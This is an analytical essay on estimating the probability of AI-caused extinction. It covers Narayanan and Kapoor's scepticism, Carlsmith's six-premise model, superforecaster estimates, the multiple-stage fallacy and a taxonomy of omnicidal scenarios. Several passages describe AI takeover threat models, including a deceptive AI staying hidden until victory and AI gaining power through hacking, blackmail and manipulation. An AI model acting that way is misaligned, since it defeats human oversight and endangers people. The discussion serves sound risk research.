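Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the word "superintelligence" obscures the important step from capability to power. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates the two, in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of human work to consist of working with AI and controlling it. According to Kalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, believers in superintelligence assume that more capable systems will inevitably be more powerful, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions, incentives and regulation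 decide how much power a system gets. A later guide on their site, also called AI as Normal Technology, describes a long causal chain between gains in capability and effects on society. On this view, benchmark scores are weak evidence of how much power a system will have, a subject that people who study regulation or how companies adopt technology know a good deal about.

This works well for AIs that people choose to deploy. But Bostrom's AI pretends to be friendly and takes power that nobody gave it. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues from history that a much smarter and better organised newcomer usually rebuilds its surroundings to suit itself, which makes the old checks and balances irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor need a reason to think that institutions would also restrain an AI that was trying to get round them. Their critics need to show how software in a data centre would gain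 control of the physical world without people's help. They usually point to advanced nanotechnology or robots that build more robots.

Xing calls appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving". He thinks they are fine in conversation or a debate, but that laws and regulations need a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences. Heidy Khlaaf, in the same CNN story, asks for claims that people can prove or disprove. Their standard is reasonable for most regulation but very hard to meet for extinction, because nobody would survive to measure it. Researchers can still test parts of the claim by measuring how well current systems hack, persuade people or direct laboratory work, and how much the results improve as the systems get smarter.

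In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that even AIs of merely human ability could defeat humanity if they quickly came to rival it in numbers and resources. He compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation. His argument depends less on intelligence and more on industry, since those AIs would need chips, electricity and eventually machines. Economists and engineers can say a lot about how fast the supply of these could grow.

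### How large the gap would be

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that self-improving AI will then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad recalls a famous 1960 model that projected an infinite human population by 2026, though the population is now about 8.3 billion.

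His main argument is that good ideas get harder to find. Computer chips doubled in capacity about every two years for decades, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the doubling continued only because of enormous increases in labour and money. If AI research follows the same pattern, progress in AI would slow unless research effort kept growing.

Recent progress does not settle this. AI systems have become much better at research tasks within a few years, but companies have also spent far more on building them, as chipmakers did. People who expect an intelligence explosion can reply that AI systems will soon supply the extra labour themselves. Whether that labour would grow faster than the problems get harder is a question for economists who study innovation as well as for AI researchers.

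Thorstad's argument applies to two of the three factors. If S means a machine a thousand times more intelligent than people, a 99% chance of success is easier to believe, but P(S) should be lower. If S means a machine somewhat better than people at every task, which is closer to what AI Impacts asked researchers about, P(S) can be high, but 99% is much harder to defend. An estimate that takes P(S) from the weaker definition and the chance of success from the stronger one will be too high.

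### The strong claim and the moderate one

Soares claims that once a superintelligence exists, the other links never matter. A more moderate claim is that they matter less as the gap in capability grows. The chess results support the moderate claim fairly well, but they count against Soares's claim unless the gap is enormous. The main argument for an enormous gap is the intelligence explosion, which Thorstad disputes. One contributor to the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED* thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's case needs some kind of radical discontinuity. Without one, the contributor finds the case plausible but sees no argument that it is certain.

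*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that people can hardly be more than 90% confident in all the assumptions behind the philosopher William MacAskill's optimism, which leaves a double-digit chance that a race to superintelligence ends in ruin. MacAskill answers that the book does not argue for a 10% chance of ruin. He is right about the book, but the more moderate claim is still alarming, because many people would want to stop the race even if the chance were much lower.

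The other links matter most in the early period, when the gap in capability between AI and humans is smallest. Titotal points out that an AI discovered early would still depend on people for its electricity and servers, and that it is hard to outthink a missile flying towards a server farm at 800 km/h. A reader replied that a malevolent AI would stay hidden until it was sure to win. Whether an AI could hide for that long depends on how well people can detect deception in the systems they build, and machine learning researchers have better evidence on that question than anyone else.

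## The case that no profession can supply the probability

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can judge the probability of extinction by AI, though people who argue over whether virologists or machine learning researchers should judge it usually assume that somebody can. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right: reasoning from past cases (induction), calculating from a theory (deduction), or asking people to trust her judgment. They think all three fail for extinction by AI, whatever the forecaster's profession.

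### Induction and the reference class

Most risk estimates are inductive. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of a crash from the crashes of similar drivers, who form her reference class. There is never a single correct class, since the insurer could group her by city, age or car. The choice hardly matters for car accidents, where Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that changing the dataset might shift the estimate by 20%. It matters more for political events. Philip Tetlock, who led the research that identified superforecasters, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but also belonged to wider classes, such as failed negotiations and forced currency conversions.

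Extinction by AI has no close precedent. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

Scott Alexander, who does give a probability, agrees that past cases won't settle it. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he notes that none of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed humanity, which suggests a risk of about 0%. But he also counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent species evolved from a human ancestor and then wiped it out, which suggests a risk of about 100%. Historians could correct the first count and palaeoanthropologists the second, but neither field has a method for deciding which set of cases applies to AI.

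### Deduction and the asteroid

Deduction requires a model of the world reliable enough to calculate from. Among extinction risks, Narayanan and Kapoor think only asteroid impact comes close. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as size rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts too rare for anyone to have seen. They use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide, and other scientists can check each step of the calculation.

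Estimates of extinction risk vary even for asteroid impacts. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) compares two estimates for the next century. Jean-Marc Salotti, a French scientist, used the record of impacts on the Moon and got about 1 in 300 million. The philosopher Toby Ord gave 1 in a million in his book *The Precipice*. The estimates differ by a factor of 300, although Ord wrote that his could easily be wrong by a factor of three, which *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* described as surprisingly confident. Definitions may explain part of the gap, since Ord's table covers any existential catastrophe, not only extinction. But both figures are tiny, and people can use the lunar record to argue about which is better.

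Estimates of the probability of AI-caused extinction have no assumptions to debate that are comparable to those behind asteroid estimates. Some forecasts of when AI will match humans assume that it will need about as much computation as a human brain, and then estimate how much the brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far weaker than the asteroid ones. The assumptions also have no bearing on whether people would lose control of AI.

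Tetlock is now involved in a project that might fill part of the gap. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, explains that its forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters of increasing size, from those that kill a thousand people to those that kill a tenth of the world's population. Harford thinks the smaller disasters, which people can observe, might well be evidence about the larger ones. Physics connects small asteroid impacts to large ones, but nobody has found a similar law connecting a thousand deaths from AI to eight billion.

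### Judgment and track records

Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster has only her judgment, and judgments vary widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read their reasons and found the same speculation about superintelligent machines that anyone might offer.

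Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superforecasters' records on other questions tell us much about rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always states the true probability of an event. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so she gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G is wrong on only about one question in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F scores better under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, it would take about a trillion.

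Those numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, so luck outweighs the difference between them. If they answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand questions would be enough under either rule, and only the thousand or so with a true probability below 1% would matter. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore exaggerate when they call the error undetectable. But even a perfect record on a thousand rare events, such as dam failures and bank collapses, would not show that F could judge the risk from a superintelligence.

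They also argue that scoring rules push estimates upwards. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is between 0.01% and 10%, with each tenfold range equally likely. Her median is about 0.3% but her mean is about 1.4%, and the rules reward her for reporting the mean. This complaint is weaker, because the mean is also the probability she should act on.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor accept

They object to using these numbers in public policy, but not to academics forecasting extinction or companies using the forecasts. They think a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a government that limits the open release of AI models, for example, must be able to explain the probability behind its decision. They set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they place the burden of proof on those who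 want restrictions.

When they reissued the essay in October 2026, they added a preface saying that people who quote a p(doom) do not intend to mislead, but that their figures are "not the result of a validated model or method". They generally favor numerical forecasts, including forecasts of AI's performance on realistic tasks and its effects on jobs. Narayanan advises the expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament. In their follow-up, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they also accept calculations of expected costs and benefits for biological risks. They cite a 2019 report, published before Covid, that warned of a respiratory pathogen killing 50 to 80 million people and estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1–2 per person a year in most countries. Specialists may therefore be able to supply defensible numbers for parts of the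 causal chain even if nobody can supply one for the whole.

### Whether decisions need a number

One reply is that governments cannot avoid choosing, and every choice implies a view of the odds. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this argument by comparing AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned against the 1986 launch without data from large statistical trials. When doing nothing is also a choice, risk managers often have to derive imprecise, contested probabilities from experts' qualitative judgments. Unlike people estimating the risk of AI-caused extinction, however, the engineers had earlier flights to learn from.

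In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith puts the probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%. He asks readers to hold his numbers "very lightly" but hopes they are better than nothing.

Suppose a safety rule would do as much harm as 10,000 deaths, but would halve the probability *p* of a catastrophe that kills a billion people. By this reckoning the rule is worth having if

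*p* × ½ × 1,000,000,000 > 10,000,

which means *p* is above 1 in 50,000. A government that weighs lives in this way and rejects the rule is acting as if the probability were lower, even if its ministers say that nobody can know.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry about this kind of arithmetic. With billions of lives at stake, a 1% risk seems to justify enormous spending, or stopping AI development altogether, so they want much better evidence for the 1%. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues instead that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent research and precautions.

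The example also assumes that someone knows the rule would halve the risk, but a p(doom) does not include that information. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that policymakers need to know what a measure would change. With an asteroid, they can compare the measure with doing nothing. It is hard to say what "doing nothing" about AI would mean, because AI exists only because people build it, and companies make their systems more controllable as part of normal business.

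In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Vaden Masrani argues that choosing an action does not require a probability, and recommends criticising the possible actions and taking the one that best survives the criticism. This method suits decisions where the objections are about cost or fairness, but someone is bound to criticise an expensive precaution by asking how likely the danger is.

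### Whether a wide range is information

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, wrote *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. She thinks estimates naturally vary because people have different information and views of the world. Changes in an estimate can be as useful as its level. Metaculus forecasters gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some news outlets were still publishing confident denials. Russia invaded on 24 February. Those forecasters soon learned whether they were right, which nobody can do with extinction.

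Another of her examples works better for AI. One person puts extinction at one in a million and another at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, moves to one in a thousand. The worrier, who had given it 80%, moves only to 10.2%. From these numbers, a reader can see how far each of them expected an attack, and can also find a mistake that would have stayed hidden if the sceptic had only called the risk "remote". The sceptic's estimate after the attack cannot be higher than 0.000001 ÷ 0.01, or one in ten thousand, because the original one in a million already included the futures with an attack.

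Ord defends putting numbers on existential risk because people could take "grave risk" to mean anything from 1% to 99%. *The case against assigning probabilities to existential risk* argues that the true uncertainty is probably about that wide, so the vague phrase may be as accurate as anyone can be.

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz says in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that predictions are all over the place "because we are clueless". But she also thinks that superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than those who give much higher figures, a judgment she could not make if she were clueless. The range of estimates gives readers reason to distrust anyone who claims that the matter is settled, but it doesn't show that the true probability lies near the middle.

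### Whether no number means zero

Alexander objects that people who refuse to give a probability often end up behaving as if it were zero. He calls the argument that a situation will be fine because nobody can predict anything about it the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. He is criticizing Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology, that existential risk from AI is one distant possibility among many, and that we should go ahead. Alexander asks whether "distant" means 33%, 5% or 1%. He adds that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, complete uncertainty about the aliens' intentions would reassure nobody.

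Alexander's rule of assigning 50% under total ignorance is hard to defend. He rejects the argument that if AI has a hundred possible outcomes, each has a 1% chance, because nobody has shown that they are equally likely. The same objection applies to two outcomes. If the outcomes are everyone dying and not everyone dying, the probability of extinction is 50%. If the second outcome is split into humans keeping control and humans surviving without it, the probability of extinction falls to 33%. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Alexander accepts that nobody is that ignorant about AI, since everybody knows that most technologies do not destroy the world.

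Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim the risk is zero. They want policies that work across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. But they also tell governments to reject restrictions on AI development, saying these would probably increase existential risk. Hickman asks how large the increase would be, and a reader of the essay asked why the pair's doubts about forecasting don't apply to this claim. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that a p(doom) of 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which puts their threshold for optimism near 0.015%.

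### How 10% gains authority

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities. Alexander points out that a fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50% chance of coming up heads, although people know far more about the fair one. In his view, a probability describes how likely the outcomes are relative to each other, and listeners who want to know how much evidence supports it can ask. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that listeners don't ask, because they are used to percentages that come from measurement.

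Evan Hubinger's estimate has circulated more widely than his reasons for it. Shendruk (2026) says in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that reputation rather than data backs such a number. She quotes his "within the next decade" correctly, then shortens it to "by 2030" a few lines later. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* attributes the figure of 10% in ten years to Jacob Coxon.

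Language models now repeat the figure too. In November 2026, Kauk questioned 241 models five times each, at every reasoning setting they offered, and the median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 for the researchers who answered the same question. Answers varied even less among models released after early March 2026 than among older ones. Anyone who checked Hubinger's figure with several chatbots would probably have received answers close to his.

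Kauk suspects that the models were repeating published figures. If so, they did not simply copy that survey, whose median was 5%, but 10% had been in print for years. Ord gave 1 in 10 for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century, and Carlsmith gave a similar figure for 2070. Longer reasoning hardly changed the models' estimates, which is easier to explain if they were recalling a figure than working one out. If they were recalling one, their agreement adds almost no evidence, as with Alvin Goldman's experts who copy one another.

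Some of the results do not fit the idea that models merely repeat published estimates. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Kauk accepts that the models' answers might partly reflect some knowledge of what AI systems can do, but the study cannot establish whether they do. The study shows how a number can appear to have independent support, but not whether anyone trusts it more as a result, because it did not test whether people believe a chatbot's estimate. Kauk suggests checking whether models still give similar answers when their developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

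## Dividing an estimate into links and matching each to a discipline

If a forecaster says only that the risk is 10%, a virologist has nothing specific to correct. If she splits the estimate into steps and gives each a probability, specialists can dispute the steps they know about. Forecasters call this decomposition, and the best-known example for AI is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith is a philosopher who wrote it as an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, so he relied on evidence from other fields for most of the steps.

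Joe Carlsmith's "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" estimates the probability, by 2070, of one kind of existential catastrophe, in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power. His argument has six premises, and he gives each a probability that assumes all the earlier ones are true.

### Six premises and the people who study them

Carlsmith worries about what he calls APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people.

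Carlsmith's first premise is that building APS systems will be possible and affordable by 2070, and in 2021 he gave it a 65% chance. This is the premise closest to machine learning, but it is partly a question for economists and hardware engineers because it depends on the price of chips and electricity. He relied on his colleagues' research and on expert opinion, and invited readers with other forecasts to substitute their own. Most people who follow AI would probably choose a higher number now.

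Carlsmith gives 80% to the premise that if people can build APS systems, they will have strong incentives to do so. He uses "incentives" loosely, so that if customers want tables and only flammable ones can be made, there is an incentive to make flammable tables. His main doubt is whether valuable tasks need planning and strategic awareness, since companies might manage with collections of specialised programs. Machine learning researchers know which designs work, but they know less than economists and managers about which ones sell.

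The alignment difficulty premise (40%) is that it will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy. The technical half of this premise is the core of alignment research. Developers select systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives. The other half concerns deployment decisions. Carlsmith expects regulation, lawsuits and public anger to discourage people from deploying doubtful systems, and expects ordinary testing to catch many problems unless a system deceives its testers. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which maps its own claims onto Carlsmith's, adds the precondition that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use,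 which machine learning researchers can test for directly.

The next link is high-impact failures, in which deployed systems seek power and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, or about six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith puts this at 65%, for reasons that are mostly about people. He expects the least responsible developers to take the risk and others to follow so they aren't left behind, and the record on climate change makes him pessimistic about international cooperation. On the other hand, earlier and smaller failures may have served as warnings, and nobody wants to be responsible for a disaster of that size. Evidence of how models misbehave in testing is relevant, but so is what safety engineers and scholars of regulation know about other dangerous industries.

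Disempowerment (40%) means the power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control. Carlsmith lists the means an AI might use, including hacking, money, automated factories, hired or blackmailed workers, political manipulation and weapons. He stresses that seeking power is much easier than getting it, since science needs laboratories and workers, and a chip factory costs billions. He also thinks people might correct their mistakes, as when nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, though he adds in a footnote that this is only his impression of the history. Historians of technology, security scholars and economists could improve on such impressions, but a machine learning researcher is no better placed to do so than Carlsmith.

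The last premise, Catastrophe, is that losing control in this way would be an existential catastrophe (95%). Someone could deny this if they thought the AI systems would create a good future anyway, perhaps because all sufficiently intelligent minds arrive at the right values. Carlsmith doubts that intelligence leads to the right values. Making a program designed to lose at chess more intelligent does not make it see that it should win. He has since described this premise as substantially a matter of philosophy and ethics rather than forecasting.

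An estimate of extinction would need a different last premise. If AI systems took over and kept everyone in comfort, all six of Carlsmith's premises could be true without anybody dying. A forecaster would have to replace the ethical question with the factual question of whether systems that had taken control would kill everyone. The answer depends on the systems' goals and on how hard it is to kill the last few thousand people, and the three-factor formula includes both in the chance that the AI succeeds. Carlsmith's 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%, therefore covers a broader outcome than extinction, but only one route to that outcome.

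### What the superforecasters answered

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have superforecasters review Carlsmith's work and give their own probabilities. Twenty-one of them answered separately in September 2022. They then questioned one another on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined. In May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

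| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | Mostly machine learning, with hardware engineering and economics |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | Mixed: machine learning, economics, business |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | Mostly machine learning, with law and regulation on decisions to deploy |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | Mixed: machine learning, safety engineering, regulation, international relations |
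| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | Mostly outside machine learning: security studies, computer security, economics, politics, biology |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | Ethics |

Carlsmith's probabilities for the first three premises, the ones nearest to machine learning, multiply to 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.21, and the superforecasters' multiply to 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58 = 0.42. For the last three premises, his multiply to 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.247, and theirs to 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.005. The superforecasters' combined probability was therefore about twice Carlsmith's for the first three premises and about one-fiftieth of his for the last three.

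The disagreement over the last three premises affects the result more than the disagreement over the first three. Combining the superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises with Carlsmith's for the last three gives about 10%, while the reverse combination gives about 0.1%.

Carlsmith and the superforecasters nearly agree about the chance of a trillion-dollar failure by 2070, which is 13.5% on his numbers and 10.4% on theirs. Carlsmith puts the chance that such a failure ends in existential catastrophe at 38%, while the superforecasters' numbers imply 2%. Some of that gap is ethical, since they were much less sure than he was that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. But their estimates of the chance of disempowerment itself still differ tenfold, at 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters. That difference comes mainly from the links furthest from machine learning.

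Forecasters who knew about AI still disagreed on those links. Good Judgment classed ten of the original 21 as AI experts. Their median for disempowerment was 13.5%, against 10% for the other eleven, and their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Ten people are too few to show much, but the result is what one would expect if the premise is mostly about something other than AI. The superforecasters may still have been wrong, since they earned their reputations on short-range questions and few of them are likely to have had much expertise in military strategy or epidemics.

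Their total did not match their premises either. The medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but the median answer for all six together was 1%. In the first round the stated total was lower than the product, at 0.3% against 0.9%. Between the rounds, the median for disempowerment fell from 13.5% to 5% and the median for catastrophe from 76.5% to 40%, yet the total rose. Medians for different questions come from different people, so they need not multiply to the median total, and the newcomers may have changed the mix of views. Still, a specialist who persuaded the whole group to change its estimate for one premise could not have predicted how its total would change.

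Good Judgment also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. The superforecasters gave AGI a 40% chance of existing by 2070. If AGI did exist by then, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Together these imply about a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe. The longer period accounts for some of the rise from 1%, though the question also had far fewer steps. Carlsmith pointed out that 40% for AGI and 80% for APS systems can both be right because the definitions differ, but he was not sure the difference was big enough to explain the gap.

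The exercise changed his views only a little. He did not find the superforecasters' written arguments persuasive, he was unsure how far to trust them on long-range questions, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people are less worried than he is. He also saw no special reason to defer to forecasters on the catastrophe premise, because it is largely a question of ethics.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

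Nate Soares thinks the number of steps did much to produce Carlsmith's low estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that people who want to look reasonably uncertain will put each step somewhere near 50%. An argument with *n* steps then comes out at about

1 ÷ 2ⁿ,

which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six, whatever the argument is about. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy.

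Multiplying is not itself a mistake. For three events A, B and C, it is always true that

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

People misjudge the conditional probabilities when they don't fully imagine that the earlier events have happened. If AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's precautions, that would be good evidence that precautions don't work well, and disempowerment should then look much more likely than it does today.

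Suppose there is a 30% chance that institutions are bad at handling AI, in which case three safeguards each have a 90% chance of failing. There is a 70% chance that institutions are good at it, in which case each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing. In either case the failures are otherwise independent. Before anything has happened, each safeguard's chance of failing is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%. A forecaster who multiplies 34% by itself three times gets 3.9%. The correct answer is

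0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.1³ = 21.9%,

because one failure is strong evidence that the institutions are bad. After the first safeguard fails, the chance that the second will fail rises to 74%, and after two failures the chance for the third is 88%.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to give each link to a different profession. If an engineer, a virologist and a strategist each estimated a 34% chance that their own safeguard would fail, the product would be more than five times too low, though none of them had made a mistake in their own field. Each would have to estimate the chance of failure assuming the earlier safeguards had already failed, and somebody would have to consider what those failures had in common.

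Carlsmith agrees that correlations matter, but replies that some claims do require many things to happen. The chance that a lottery winner is struck by lightning while a shark is eating her should be tiny, however one splits it up. He thinks the case for AI doom contains at least three separate claims: that advanced AI arrives, that aligning it is hard, and that people fail to align it and die as a result. He suggests that very fast progress in AI, or general incompetence among the institutions that should respond, could make the later premises correlated. But how easy alignment is seems to have little to do with how soon advanced AI arrives or how well governments react.

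Soares's numbers suggest roughly how large the effect is. He gave the three premises in Carlsmith's shorter version of the argument 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. With the six premises he got 69%, and he suspected that he had fallen for the fallacy. Doubling the number of steps lowered his estimate by eight points, which is small compared with the gap between his 69% and Carlsmith's original 5%. Good Judgment had asked the superforecasters a question about the fallacy, and their stated total was five times the product of their premises. Even so, it was only a fifth of Carlsmith's 5%.

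Soares has a better objection about the disempowerment premise. He thinks that very few levels of capability would let an AI do a trillion dollars of damage without also letting it kill everyone. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this and was considering a higher probability for disempowerment. If Soares is right, the premise depends partly on how abruptly AI abilities improve, and machine learning researchers have evidence about that. The disempowerment link would then be closer to their field than the table suggests, though they would still need other people to say what those abilities could accomplish in the world.

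### Splitting up survival instead

A forecaster can also divide the estimate into conditions for survival instead of conditions for catastrophe. Soares gives an example in which humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and AI researchers become competent at working on it. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might put these at 50%, 75% and 60%, which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares does not endorse those figures. He objects that Carlsmith made catastrophe depend on a long series of conditions and so assigned all the remaining probability to survival.

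Carlsmith replied that humanity does not need all three, because it might survive even if AI arrives sooner, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. This is a good reply to the example, but it is still necessary to try both approaches. Someone who accepted 5% for catastrophe and 22.5% for survival would have answers that add up to only 27.5%, so, other dangers aside, she would have to change at least one of them.

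Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's work, makes a similar complaint. In a strategy board game, he says, players often aim for positions from which they are likely to win. For AI, that might mean the major developers have agreed to slow down and safe systems help stop anyone from deploying a dangerous one. Readers of Carlsmith's premises have to picture a disaster instead, and Lifland thinks this leads them to imagine one AI system going wrong and forget how many developers there could be. If ten developers each had an independent 95% chance of avoiding a disastrous mistake, the probability that all ten would avoid one would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

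Carlsmith thought a full account of winning would be too broad because it would have to cover human misuse of AI and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland granted that the wider scope would make the project harder, but still wanted to know which situations would be stable enough to avoid catastrophe. The answer depends partly on how many companies or states could afford to build an APS system and whether others could stop them, which are questions for people who study industries, export controls and arms control agreements.

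### Routes that the premises leave out

All this concerns one route to catastrophe. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, try to cover every way in which AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans. Their five categories are killings that no one intended and killings intended by a state, an institution such as a company, a small group of individuals, or an AI. Every such event falls into at least one of them.

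They illustrate each category with a story. In the one where nobody intends to kill, robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy and the electorate, solar panels and machines replace farmland, and people starve. In the story about states, armies program swarms of drones to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses a line, and small clashes grow into a war that kills nearly everyone. A robotics company at war with its own government releases a pathogen, hoping to use its private vaccine to bargain. Terrorists rehearse a worldwide attack in simulations until they have fixed the flaws in their plan. An AI that makes content for a social media company obtains a stolen copy of a more capable system, takes over the internet, and eventually uses humans as raw material.

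Only the last of these fits Carlsmith's premises well. The drones attack because their governments programmed them to, and voters and courts give the robots their rights. Carlsmith knows that his figure leaves such cases out. He added a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't quite fit his premises, but set aside cases where AI gives power to the wrong people.

An estimate of extinction from AI would have to add the routes together:

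P(extinction) = P(no intent) + P(states) + P(institutions) + P(individuals) + P(AI).

Adding the probabilities works only if no event belongs to two categories, so Critch and Tsimerman put each event in the first one that fits. An AI that talked terrorists into releasing a virus would count under individuals, but an estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI might also include it. Someone who added Carlsmith's 5% to a terrorism expert's figure could count that case twice.

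Each route has different links, which call for different specialists. The starvation scenario depends on agricultural economics and law, and the drone war on military strategy. Machine learning expertise is most relevant to the route where the AI intends to kill, but in that scenario the AI also wins a world war with help from human allies, which is largely outside the field.

The classification covers every case because its questions leave no gaps, not because anyone has found evidence for each scenario. It gives no probabilities, and the scenarios depend on robots taking over mining, manufacturing and fighting quite quickly. It can help a forecaster decide whom to consult, but not how worried to be. She may also have to ask a demographer about extinction through falling birth rates, which Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out because nobody is killed.

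### What survives the objections

Carlsmith's total is weak evidence on its own. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 0.1% to 40%, and he said that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Comparing forecasters is more reliable, because they considered the same premises and any bias from splitting the argument into six steps probably affected them all. Including some of the other people who reviewed Carlsmith's work gives better evidence about where forecasters disagree.

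| Forecaster | First three premises | Last three premises | All six multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 0.00015 | 0.0015 | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters | 0.42 | 0.005 | 0.2% |
| Joe Carlsmith | 0.21 | 0.25 | 5% |
| Neel Nanda | 0.23 | 0.40 | 9% |
| Eli Lifland | 0.44 | 0.68 | 30% |
| Nate Soares | 0.77 | 0.90 | 69% |

Lifland and the superforecasters gave almost the same estimates for timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty, yet Lifland's overall estimate is about 140 times higher. Nanda, who works in machine learning, was close to Carlsmith on those premises and higher on the rest.

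Other pairs disagree in different places. Soares's estimate is about 3.7 times Carlsmith's on both the first three premises and the last three. Thorstad differs from Carlsmith more on the first three. He gave alignment difficulty a probability of only 0.1% and wanted a stronger argument that capable planners would seek power at all. Experiments on AI systems could help settle Thorstad's dispute with Carlsmith, but they would help much less with the one between Lifland and the superforecasters.

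## Whether nanotechnology or robots could replace human labour in a takeover

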